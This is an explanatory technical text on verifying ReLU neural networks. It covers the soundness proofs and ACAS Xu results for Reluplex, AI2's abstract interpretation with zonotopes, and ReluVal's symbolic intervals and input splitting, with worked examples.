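Reluplex's soundness proof has to cover both answers, SAT and UNSAT, and SAT is easier. A pivot rewrites the equations without changing their solutions, an update keeps them true, and the bounds only get tighter. ReluSuccess then checks every bound and every ReLU pair. The final values therefore satisfy all the original constraints, so the value of x is a real counterexample.

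An UNSAT answer is correct because Reluplex never rules out a counterexample. Pivots and updates don't exclude the values that the network computes on a counterexample. Derived bounds don't exclude them either, because they follow from constraints that these values satisfy. At a split, z is either at least 0 or at most 0 in the counterexample, so at least one of the two subproblems still contains it.

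We still need to show that simplex can't wrongly close that subproblem. Suppose a basic variable is currently too low, while its value in the counterexample is within bounds. Its equation holds for both sets of values, so at least one non-basic variable in the equation must differ between them in a direction that would raise the basic variable. That non-basic variable has slack, because it can move towards its value in the counterexample without leaving its bounds. Simplex returns UNSAT only when no variable has slack. So if a counterexample exists, at least one subproblem always stays open, and Reluplex can't return UNSAT.

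Reluplex is complete only if its splitting strategy always finishes. Splitting on every ReLU at the start always finishes, because it leaves finitely many linear programs and simplex with Bland's rule finishes on each, but this is the brute-force method that Reluplex is meant to avoid. The five-repair strategy also finishes, because each round of bound repairs ends after finitely many pivots, Reluplex repairs each pair only a fixed number of times before splitting on it, and there are finitely many pairs.

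These proofs assume exact arithmetic. The implementation used floating-point numbers, which are at least ten times as fast as exact fractions but introduce rounding errors, so the proofs don't fully guarantee its results.

### Against general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues built their implementation around GLPK, an open-source linear programming solver, and ran it on the ACAS Xu networks. They first compared it with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. The comparison used eight queries on two of the networks, each testing whether a given output could reach a given value. Every solver had a four-hour limit.

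| Solver | Queries solved | Times in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040, 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |

Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and the lack of direct support for ReLUs. According to its logs, Gurobi took about a second on queries it could solve without splitting and timed out whenever it had to split.

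All eight queries in the comparison were satisfiable, so it measured how fast the solvers found a satisfying input, not how fast they could prove that none exists. The Gurobi encoding also used the same very large constant for every ReLU instead of bounds calculated for each neuron. This makes the linear relaxation very loose, which makes splitting much less effective. Gurobi might have done considerably better with good bounds.

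### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The main evaluation covered ten properties, including the two described in the first section. Four applied to many networks and six to one network each. In the table, "depth" is the largest number of nested splits the search reached, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Seconds | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
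| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | holds | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| | 4 | timeout | – | – | – |
| 2. Same inputs: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 1 | holds | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| | 35 | violated | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
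| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – | – |
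| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": strong left | 1 | holds | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10. Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 5. The proofs were slow. The 41 for property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing time, or about 2.7 hours per network, and the single proof for property 6 took about 50 hours.

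The size of the input region explains much of the variation in running time. Properties 3 and 4 restrict the distance to the intruder to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the angle to it to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Proving them took about 11 and 5 minutes per network on average. Reluplex did not finish checking property 7, which allows distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every angle and heading, and wide ranges of speeds for both aircraft.

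Not every counterexample revealed a fault in a network. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. They were behaving as intended, and the expectation behind property 2 was wrong. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output on that input differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

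Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per proved network on Property 1, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues report that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states of all the others. That is about 30 splits along one branch of the search, and the depths in the table are of the same order, from 21 to 69. Even 30 nested splits could produce a billion subproblems, so the search must also have closed most branches well before they reached that depth.

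### Local robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs, with five values of δ, the largest change allowed in any coordinate. UNSAT means the network is robust at that input. Times are in seconds.

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT, 135 | SAT, 239 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 57 |
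| 2 | UNSAT, 5,880 | UNSAT, 1,167 | UNSAT, 285 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 5 |
| 3 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 1 |
| 4 | SAT, 2 | SAT, 977 | SAT, 1,168 | UNSAT, 656 | UNSAT, 7 |
| 5 | UNSAT, 14,560 | UNSAT, 4,344 | UNSAT, 1,331 | UNSAT, 221 | UNSAT, 6 |

For inputs 1 and 4, the largest safe δ is between 0.025 and 0.05, and repeatedly halving the interval would locate it more precisely. Proofs took much longer as δ grew. At input 5, a tenfold increase in δ raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. The times for finding counterexamples don't follow this pattern, because a search can stop as soon as it finds one.

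In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) attribute Reluplex's speed on small input regions to the bounds. Most weighted sums keep the same sign throughout such a region, so Reluplex can fix those ReLUs without splitting. At the time, their implementation could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness was feasible only for networks with a few dozen.

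The Reluplex paper also tests a condition on the scores instead of the label: no advisory's score may change by ε or more when the input moves by up to δ. This condition makes sense even near the boundary between two advisories, where a tiny movement can legitimately change the label. It splits into separate queries for the individual scores, which can run in parallel. With δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.03, the hardest of five proofs took 38,161 seconds in sequence and 9,145 seconds on five machines. For the same input with ε = 0.02, Reluplex found a violation, and the time fell from 7,548 seconds in sequence to 785 seconds on five machines. The speedup can be more than fivefold because the whole run can stop as soon as one machine finds a counterexample.

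## How does AI2 prove a property with an abstraction?

AI2 encloses all the allowed inputs in a geometric shape and goes through the network only once, whereas Reluplex works through combinations of ReLU states one branch at a time. If the shape AI2 computes for the output contains only acceptable values, the property holds.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced the underlying theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977 as a way to prove facts about programs without running them. A ReLU network is also a program, and Urban (2020), in *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, writes a small one as code, with one assignment for each weighted sum, followed by a line that sets the value to zero if it is negative. The code has no loops, which makes it simpler than most programs, though a large network has far more variables.

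Let f be a layer or a whole network. Its concrete transformer T applies f to every member of a set:

T(X) = {f(x) : x in X}

A verifier that could compute this set would only need to compare it with the acceptable outputs. But X is usually infinite or far too large to list. Abstract interpretation therefore uses shapes from a fixed family, the abstract domain, in which every shape has a short description such as a list of bounds. The method involves three functions:

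- The abstraction function α takes a set of vectors and returns a shape that contains it.
- The concretisation function γ takes the description of a shape and returns the set of all vectors inside it.
- The abstract transformer T# takes a shape around the inputs of f and returns a shape around its outputs.

The abstract transformer is sound if, for every shape a,

T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

In other words, applying f to any vector in the old shape gives a vector in the new one. If this holds for each layer, it holds for the whole network, because each layer starts from a shape that contains every vector the previous layer can produce. To prove that all inputs in X give outputs in an acceptable set C, AI2 therefore only needs to check that γ(T#(α(X))) ⊆ C, where T# is now the abstract transformer of the whole network.

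Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that no automatic tool can be sound, always finish and prove every true property of programs in general, because program correctness is undecidable. Reluplex shows that this limit does not apply to ReLU networks, so AI2's incompleteness is a design choice.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on a set of four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The map to analyse multiplies each point by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), which gives

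z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂.

The property is z₁ ≥ −2. It holds, since z₁ is −1, 1, −1 and 2 at the four points.

A box gives each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. A zonotope writes each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of error terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which ranges over an interval, usually [−1, 1]. Coordinates can share error terms, so a zonotope can represent two values that rise and fall together. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

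| Domain | Shape around the four points | Integer points inside | Resulting range of z₁ | Proves z₁ ≥ −2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 | 9 | −3 to 3 | No |
| Zonotope | (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) | 7 | −2 to 2 | Yes |
| Polyhedron | x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1, x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁, x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ x₁ | 5 | −1 to 2 | Yes |

The box fails because it treats the coordinates as independent. Its lower bound of −3 comes from the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four points. For the zonotope, substituting the two formulas into 2x₁ − x₂ gives

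z₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃.

Both coordinates contain ε₁, so part of it cancels. The coefficients' absolute values sum to 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so z₁ ranges from −2 to 2.

Boxes can fail even when no ReLU is unstable. In one of Urban's examples, every hidden ReLU is active for all inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. On these inputs the network is therefore an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), with outputs 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 and x₁ + x₂ − 1. The first output always exceeds the second by at least 3. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 10] for the first and [−4, 4] for the second, which overlap, so it can't prove which output is larger. Zonotopes lose no precision on this network because they represent the result of an affine map exactly.

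Polyhedra are the most precise of the three domains but the slowest. Singh writes in *Safe and Robust Deep Learning* that analyzing a single ReLU with polyhedra can take time exponential in the number of neurons and constraints. When Gehr and colleagues tried polyhedra in AI2, the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks, so they reported results only for boxes and zonotopes.

### Layers as conditional affine maps

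Gehr and colleagues did not design separate rules for each type of layer. They rewrote every layer as a conditional affine transformation, or CAT function, which can take three forms:

- an affine map, W · x + b
- a list of cases, each with a condition and a CAT function to apply if the condition holds
- one CAT function followed by another

The conditions can only compare two coordinates or compare one coordinate with zero, and a case can combine several such comparisons with "and".

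The ReLU for a single coordinate has two cases. If the coordinate is at least 0, the ReLU leaves the vector unchanged. If the coordinate is negative, the ReLU multiplies the vector by the identity matrix with that coordinate's row replaced by zeros. A fully connected layer with n neurons is an affine map followed by n of these ReLUs, one for each coordinate.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is also an affine map, with a matrix that is mostly zeros. A 2 × 2 filter has nine positions on a 4 × 4 image, so the matrix has nine rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the filter's four weights in the columns for the pixels the filter covers at that position. The first row uses columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the second uses columns 2, 3, 6 and 7. Once written as a matrix, the layer works like a fully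 connected one.

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each block. AI2 first multiplies by a matrix that reorders the values so that each block's values are adjacent. It then handles each 2 × 2 block with a function that has four cases, one for each possible position of the largest value. If a block holds 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third case applies, and its matrix keeps only the 2.

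Any abstract domain that can handle affine maps and cases can therefore handle all these layers. To handle cases, the domain needs two operations on shapes. The meet, written ⊓, returns a shape that contains the part of a given shape where a condition holds. The join, written ⊔, returns a shape that contains two given shapes. Either result may also contain extra points. The domain also needs an empty shape, ⊥, for cases that can't occur.

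### The ReLU step

To apply a ReLU to one coordinate, AI2 takes the meet of the current shape with each half-space, applies the matching case to each part and joins the results. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this by adding ReLUs to the four-point example, so that y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂). After the matrix, the zonotope is

(0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃).

The rest of the analysis goes as follows:

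1. The meet with z₁ ≥ 0 keeps the formula but restricts ε₂ to [0, 1]. The meet with z₁ < 0 restricts ε₂ to [−1, 0].
2. The first part stays unchanged, because the ReLU is active there. In the second part the first coordinate becomes 0, which leaves (0, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃), the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).
3. The segment lies inside the first part, so the join is simply the first part.
4. The second coordinate is at least 1 everywhere, so its meet with z₂ < 0 is empty and the second ReLU changes nothing.

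The first step loses precision. Cutting a zonotope with a straight line usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) note in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there is no single best zonotope around that shape. Their method narrows the error terms' intervals to the values the condition allows. In this example, narrowing one interval at a time would achieve nothing, because ε₂ can be as low as −1 while z₁ is still 0.

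The restriction to [0, 1] is nevertheless sound, because other values of the error terms produce the same points. Where z₂ = 2 + s, for s between −1 and 1, the full zonotope covers z₁ from −(2 − |s|) to 2 − |s|. The restricted zonotope covers z₁ from −(1 − |s|) to 2 − |s|, so it includes every point with z₁ ≥ 0, along with some with negative z₁.

AI2 can now check properties on the final zonotope. The first is that the network prefers label 2, which Gehr and colleagues write as y₂ ≥ y₁. Subtracting the two formulas gives

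y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃.

Since ε₂ is at most 1 and ε₃ is at least −1, the difference is never negative, so the property holds. AI2 reaches the same result by negating the condition and finding that the meet of the final zonotope with y₂ < y₁ is empty. The four true outputs are (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2). Two of these are ties, so the strict version y₂ > y₁ would be false.

The second property, y₁ ≥ 0, is true of every ReLU output, but AI2 can't prove it with this zonotope because the zonotope contains the point (−1, 2). The formula gives this point when ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0 and ε₃ = 1.

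Boxes give y₁ in [0, 3] and y₂ in [1, 3], which proves y₁ ≥ 0 but not y₂ ≥ y₁, the opposite of the zonotope result. So although zonotopes are usually more precise, they don't prove everything that boxes can.

### Keeping the pieces apart

The small network for |x| shows how much a join can matter. Its weighted sums are x and −x. The property to prove is that the output y = h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1.2 for x in [−1, 1].

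Boxes give the same bounds that Reluplex derives forwards from the input. They only show that y lies in [0, 2], so the proof fails. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but the box doesn't record that one sum is the negative of the other.

A zonotope does. With x = ε, the weighted sums are (ε, −ε), a line segment. The first ReLU cuts it at ε = 0. Suppose that AI2 now skips the join and carries both pieces forward:

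- For ε in [0, 1], h₁ = ε and h₂ = 0, so y = ε, which lies in [0, 1].
- For ε in [−1, 0], h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −ε, so y = −ε, which also lies in [0, 1].

Every possible output is therefore in [0, 1], below the limit of 1.2. Reluplex produces the same two cases when it splits on the first ReLU.

Keeping two separate boxes would not have helped, because the first would be [0, 1] × [−1, 1], which still allows an output of 2. A single zonotope can also give [0, 1] if its shape is well chosen, and the later tool DeepZ computes such a shape directly.

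AI2 keeps pieces separate with a powerset domain, in which each element is a set of shapes and represents their union. Joining two elements combines their shapes into one set without losing precision. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of shapes, so without a limit the number would grow towards 2ⁿ.

Gehr and colleagues therefore limit the number of shapes to N, which makes the domain a bounded powerset. When there are more than N shapes, AI2 replaces the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres with their join, and repeats this until at most N remain. ZonotopeN denotes this domain with up to N zonotopes, so the |x| proof needs Zonotope2. Users can raise N for more precision, and the running time grows only polynomially with N.

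### What a failed proof means

When AI2 can't prove a property, either the final shape contains an unacceptable output or AI2's approximate meet couldn't rule one out. In both cases, the network may be unable to produce such an output. In the four-point example, the point (−1, 2) violates y₁ ≥ 0 only because of the approximation. Putting its error terms into the original input zonotope gives the input (0.5, 2). On this input, the weighted sums are (−1, 2) and the true output is (0, 2), which satisfies y₁ ≥ 0.

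A failed proof also doesn't show whether the property is true or false. For the |x| network, boxes give an output range of [0, 2], so the analysis can't prove a limit of either 1.2 or 0.9. The property is true for 1.2 but false for 0.9, where x = 1 is a counterexample that the analysis doesn't supply.

Such an analysis can refute a property only if the entire final shape lies outside the acceptable set, because then every allowed input violates the condition. This rarely happens in robustness checks, because the network usually classifies the original image correctly. If the shape lies only partly outside the set, the result is inconclusive, and a user can try a more precise domain, a smaller input region or a complete verifier.

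### Tests on image classifiers

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks trained on two image sets: MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For each set they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones. The larger convolutional network had about 53,000 neurons. The fully connected networks ranged from three layers of 20 neurons to nine layers of 200 (1,800 neurons).

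The properties concerned brightening, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a bound δ, each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ can independently take any value from its current one up to 1, while the remaining pixels stay fixed. For example, if δ = 0.2 and an image has pixels 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first stays at 0.6, the second can take any value in [0.85, 1] and the third any value in [0.9, 1]. The set of allowed images is a box, so both boxes and zonotopes represent it exactly.

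Ten images from each set and six bounds (0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085) gave 60 properties per network. For the handwritten 8 from the first section, AI2 proved in one run that a convolutional network labels every variant allowed by the largest bound as 8.

On both convolutional networks, AI2 proved all ten properties at the smallest bound and at least one at the largest. The result at the smallest bound is modest because only pixels that are already almost white can change, and by at most 0.001. The choice of domain mattered more at larger bounds. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes at 0.025 or above, but proved 80% of them with zonotopes at 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network, where AI2 proved the same properties with both domains at 0.065 and 0.085.

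The fully connected networks with nine layers of 200 neurons gave these results:

| Image set | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

These are not success rates on true properties, because some of the unproved properties may be false.

Sets of zonotopes proved even more properties, but the size of the gain is unclear. Gehr and colleagues report that on the MNIST network, Zonotope64 proved more than single zonotopes at each of the four bounds from 0.025 up. That implies at least 47 proofs, but elsewhere they give its total for this network as 45. On CIFAR-10, Zonotope64 proved more at four of the five bounds where there was room for improvement.

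AI2 took up to a minute and a half per property on the MNIST convolutional network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 one. On the fully connected MNIST networks, it averaged less than 10 seconds per property with single zonotopes and took no more than a few minutes with any of the reported domains. Reluplex often took hours on the larger of these networks.

### Comparing defences

AI2 can also measure how much a change in training improves provable robustness. Gehr and colleagues compared three defences against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that computes a direction in which an image is likely to become misclassified and takes one step along it. They retrained the MNIST convolutional network with each defence:

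- GSS adds a term based on the FGSM attack to the quantity that training minimises.
- Ensemble does something similar with attacks computed on other networks.
- MMSTV trains on images altered by a stronger version of FGSM that takes several steps.

GSS and MMSTV are named after the initials of the researchers who proposed them.

For each of 20 random images, Gehr and colleagues computed the attack direction and considered all images on the line segment from the original to a distance δ in that direction. This line segment is a zonotope with one error term. They used binary search to find the largest δ for which AI2 could prove that the label stays the same, and called this δ the verified bound.

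| Network | Average verified bound |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the largest verified bound for all 20 images. In a separate example, the original network misclassified a 0 as a 9 after an FGSM step of size 0.3. AI2 proved that no step up to that size along the attack direction changes the MMSTV network's label for that image.

The bounds cover only one line through each image, so an attack in another direction could still succeed at a much smaller distance. They are also lower limits on the safe distance along that line, and they depend on how well zonotopes fit the network. MMSTV's eightfold advantage over the original network may therefore arise partly because its network is easier to analyse. Two networks can behave almost identically and still differ in how easy they are to analyse. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*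 describes a theorem that any robust network can be approximated as closely as one likes by another whose robustness can be proved even with boxes, although constructing the second network probably takes exponential time.

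## How does ReluVal combine bounds with splitting the input?

Like AI2, ReluVal computes bounds in a single pass through the network. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, AI2 stops, but ReluVal cuts the input region in half and computes new bounds for each half. It repeats this until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample. Reluplex also splits the problem, but on the states of ReLUs. Because ReluVal only divides the ranges of the inputs, it doesn't need a linear programming solver.

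### The dependency problem

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying [a, b] by a negative weight w gives [wb, wa]. A ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

ReluVal's bounds are sound, meaning that the output interval for an input region always contains the network's output at every point in that region. Wang and colleagues prove this from two facts. First, interval arithmetic gives the network's exact output when the input is a single point. Second, if one input region lies inside another, its output interval lies inside the other's. A single point counts as a region, so its exact output must lie inside the output interval of any region that contains it.

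The intervals can be much too wide, though, because each operation treats its operands as unrelated. For x in [0, 1], 2x − x equals x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], as if the two occurrences of x could take different values. This error, called the dependency problem, affects almost every neural network, since all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs.

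The running example in the ReluVal paper is a small network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are the distance to an intruder, x in [4, 6], and the intruder's angle of approach, y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(2x + 3y) and ReLU(x + y), and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

| Method | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
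|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| Symbolic intervals | 2x + 3y | x + y | x + 2y, so [6, 16] |
| Plain intervals, y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| Plain intervals, y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

Plain intervals fail to prove the property because their upper bound of 22 is too high. No input produces that output, since the first neuron would have to be 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second would have to be 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. The other rows show ReluVal's two remedies. Symbolic intervals give the exact range here. Halving the range of y gives [2, 20] over the two halves together, which is wider than the exact range but just narrow enough to prove the property.

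### Symbolic intervals

A symbolic interval bounds a neuron's value from below and above with two linear expressions in the network's inputs. In the first hidden layer, both expressions equal the weighted sum. In later layers, ReluVal builds the upper expression by multiplying each positive weight by the upper expression of the neuron it connects from and each negative weight by that neuron's lower expression, then adding the products and the bias. For the lower expression, it uses lower expressions with positive weights and upper expressions with negative weights.

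Terms in the same input variable can then cancel. In the example, subtracting x + y from 2x + 3y leaves x + 2y. ReluVal computes numeric bounds for an expression by substituting the ends of the input ranges, so the maximum of x + 2y is 6 + 2 · 5 = 16 and the minimum is 4 + 2 · 1 = 6.

If a network had no unstable ReLUs, this would give the exact range of every output. The loss of precision comes from the rule for ReLUs, which Liu and colleagues set out in full:

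| Bounds on the weighted sum | New lower expression | New upper expression |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expression is never negative (active) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Upper expression is never positive (inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, but the upper expression is never negative | 0 | unchanged |
| Unstable, and the upper expression can be negative | 0 | its maximum, as a constant |

Suppose a neuron deep in the network has the lower expression x − 2 and the upper expression x + 1, with x in [0, 3]. ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 because it can be negative, and keeps the upper one because it is always at least 1. If the upper expression were x − 1 instead, it could be negative and would not be a valid upper bound on the ReLU's output, which is never below 0. ReluVal would replace it with its maximum, 2. The neuron would then have the range [0, 2], and ReluVal would no longer track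 how it depends on x. An unstable ReLU in the first hidden layer always loses its symbolic form like this, because its lower and upper expressions are the same.

In the small network for |x|, for example, both ReLUs are unstable on [−1, 1], so both lose their symbolic form. ReluVal then computes an output range of [0, 2], the same as with AI2's boxes, so the limit of 1.2 remains unproved.

### Halving the input

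ReluVal now checks the middle of the region, x = 0, where the output is 0 and doesn't violate the property. It then splits the region there, which produces the same two cases as Reluplex's split on the first ReLU. Both ReLUs are stable on each piece, so the symbolic bounds give the exact output range, [0, 1], and the property holds.

In general, ReluVal does the following with each piece of the input region:

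1. Compute symbolic intervals through the network. If the output bounds meet the condition, drop the piece.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint. If the output violates the condition, return that input as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, halve the range of one input and put both new pieces on the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds on the whole region. The pieces form a binary tree, and a piece's depth is the number of halvings that led to it.

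Halving an input range narrows the bounds even when no ReLU changes, as in the steering example. It can also make unstable ReLUs stable, which restores their symbolic form. The |x| network is a lucky case because the midpoint of its input range is exactly where the ReLUs change state.

### Which input to halve

When a network has several inputs, ReluVal has to choose which input's range to halve. It estimates how strongly each input influences the output by bounding the derivative of the output with respect to that input. It calculates these bounds backwards from the output weights, using a derivative of 1 for an active ReLU, 0 for an inactive one, and the interval [0, 1] for an unstable one. For each input, it then multiplies the largest possible absolute value of the derivative by the width of the input's range, and it halves the range of the input with the largest product.

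In the steering example, the derivatives are 1 for x and 2 for y, and the ranges have widths 2 and 4. Multiplying each derivative by its width gives 2 and 8, so ReluVal would split y. This is the right choice because halving x instead would give [1, 21] with plain intervals, which is too wide to prove the limit of 20.

The same derivatives can make splitting unnecessary. If the output always rises or always falls as an input increases, the output's extreme values occur at the ends of that input's range, so ReluVal replaces the range with its two end values. When a property compares two scores, the relevant derivative is that of their difference.

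Knowing the derivative's sign also helps ReluVal find counterexamples. Suppose the output of the |x| network must not exceed 0.999. On [0, 1] the output is x, and repeated halving reaches a violating midpoint, 1 − 1/1,024, only at depth ten. But the derivative on this interval is always 1, so ReluVal can go straight to x = 1, where the output is largest.

The most influential input is not always the best one to halve. *ReluDiff* (2020), which extends this kind of analysis to compare two closely related networks, gives an example with the output bounds [5, 15] + [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [4, 17]. The first term is ReLU(5x₁) with x₁ in [1, 3]. Halving x₁ gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], whose union is still [4, 17], because this ReLU is always active and the bounds on its term were already exact.

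Suppose the other two terms are ReLU(2x₂) and ReLU(x₂), with x₂ in [−1, 1]. Splitting the range of x₂ in half and using symbolic intervals gives tighter bounds of [5, 15] and [5, 16]. But ReluVal's influence score is 10 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so the score alone would select x₁. ReluVal's check for monotone inputs corrects this mistake, because the derivative for x₁ is always 5 and ReluVal can fix x₁ at its end values. In a larger network, an input that isn't monotone can also have a strong influence but contribute little error, and the check doesn't help there. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) therefore chooses inputs by a score that accounts for the over-approximation inside the network. It also looks for counterexamples at points derived from the symbolic bounds, instead of only at the midpoint.

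### Checking pieces in parallel

Each piece is a separate problem, so many processor cores can work at once. But some parts of the tree are much deeper than others, and nobody knows in advance which. In early versions, most threads finished and sat idle while a few kept splitting. Starting a new thread for every piece would waste time on scheduling. Wang and colleagues instead had the program identify the parts likely to be deep and redistribute them among idle threads while it ran.

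ReluVal can also continue after the first counterexample, to find where a network is safe. In one test, the property required an ACAS Xu network to advise a strong right turn at any distance between 400 and 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal divided this range into about 262,000 pieces. It proved the property on 163,915 of them, which covered the distances up to 6,402.36 feet, and found a counterexample in each of 98,229 others. One piece, presumably at the boundary, remained undecided.

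### Why the bounds converge

Repeated halving would be of little use if the bounds stopped improving at some point. Wang and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz argument. Let F(X) be the interval that plain interval arithmetic computes for a region X, and let w stand for width, where the width of a region is that of its widest input range. F is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

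w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X)

for every region X inside the original one. A ReLU never widens an interval, so its constant is 1. A layer's weighted sums widen intervals by at most the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a finite L for the whole network.

Now divide each input's range into N equal parts, compute an output interval for every resulting box, and take the union. By a standard theorem of interval analysis, the width of this union exceeds the width of the true output range by at most

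2L · w(X) / N.

The excess goes to zero as N grows. Symbolic bounds are never looser than plain ones, so they converge too. ReluVal doesn't divide all the inputs evenly, but each time it halves an input, that input's influence score falls, so it tends to return to every input that matters.

For the |x| network, the hidden layer's constant is 1 and the output layer's is 2, so L = 2. With w(X) = 2, the excess is at most 8/N. By this formula, guaranteeing an upper bound of 1.2 when the true maximum is 1 takes N = 40 pieces, although two are enough in practice. The theorem shows that splitting eventually works, but it can greatly overestimate how many pieces are needed.

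Wang and colleagues add that networks with small Lipschitz constants should converge faster. But the constant L here comes from the interval calculation, and it can be large even when the network's output hardly varies.

### Is ReluVal complete?

Consider a network with one input x in [0, 1] and the output

y = ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 1/3).

Two identical hidden neurons feed the output y with weights 1 and −1, so y is always 0 and the property that y is at most 0 holds.

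On a piece that lies entirely to one side of 1/3, both ReLUs are stable and ReluVal computes exactly 0. But halving [0, 1] only cuts at fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so at every depth some piece [a, b] has 1/3 strictly inside it. Both ReLUs are unstable on that piece, and the rule gives each the range from 0 to b − 1/3. The upper bound on y is then b − 1/3, which is always positive.

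| Depth | Piece around 1/3 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0.667 |
| 1 | [0, 1/2] | 0.167 |
| 3 | [1/4, 3/8] | 0.042 |
| 5 | [5/16, 11/32] | 0.0104 |
| 6 | [21/64, 11/32] | 0.0104 |
| 7 | [21/64, 43/128] | 0.0026 |

In exact arithmetic, ReluVal never proves that y is at most 0. The check for monotone inputs doesn't help, because the derivative's bounds are [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. ReluVal proves that y is at most 0.01 at a splitting depth of seven.

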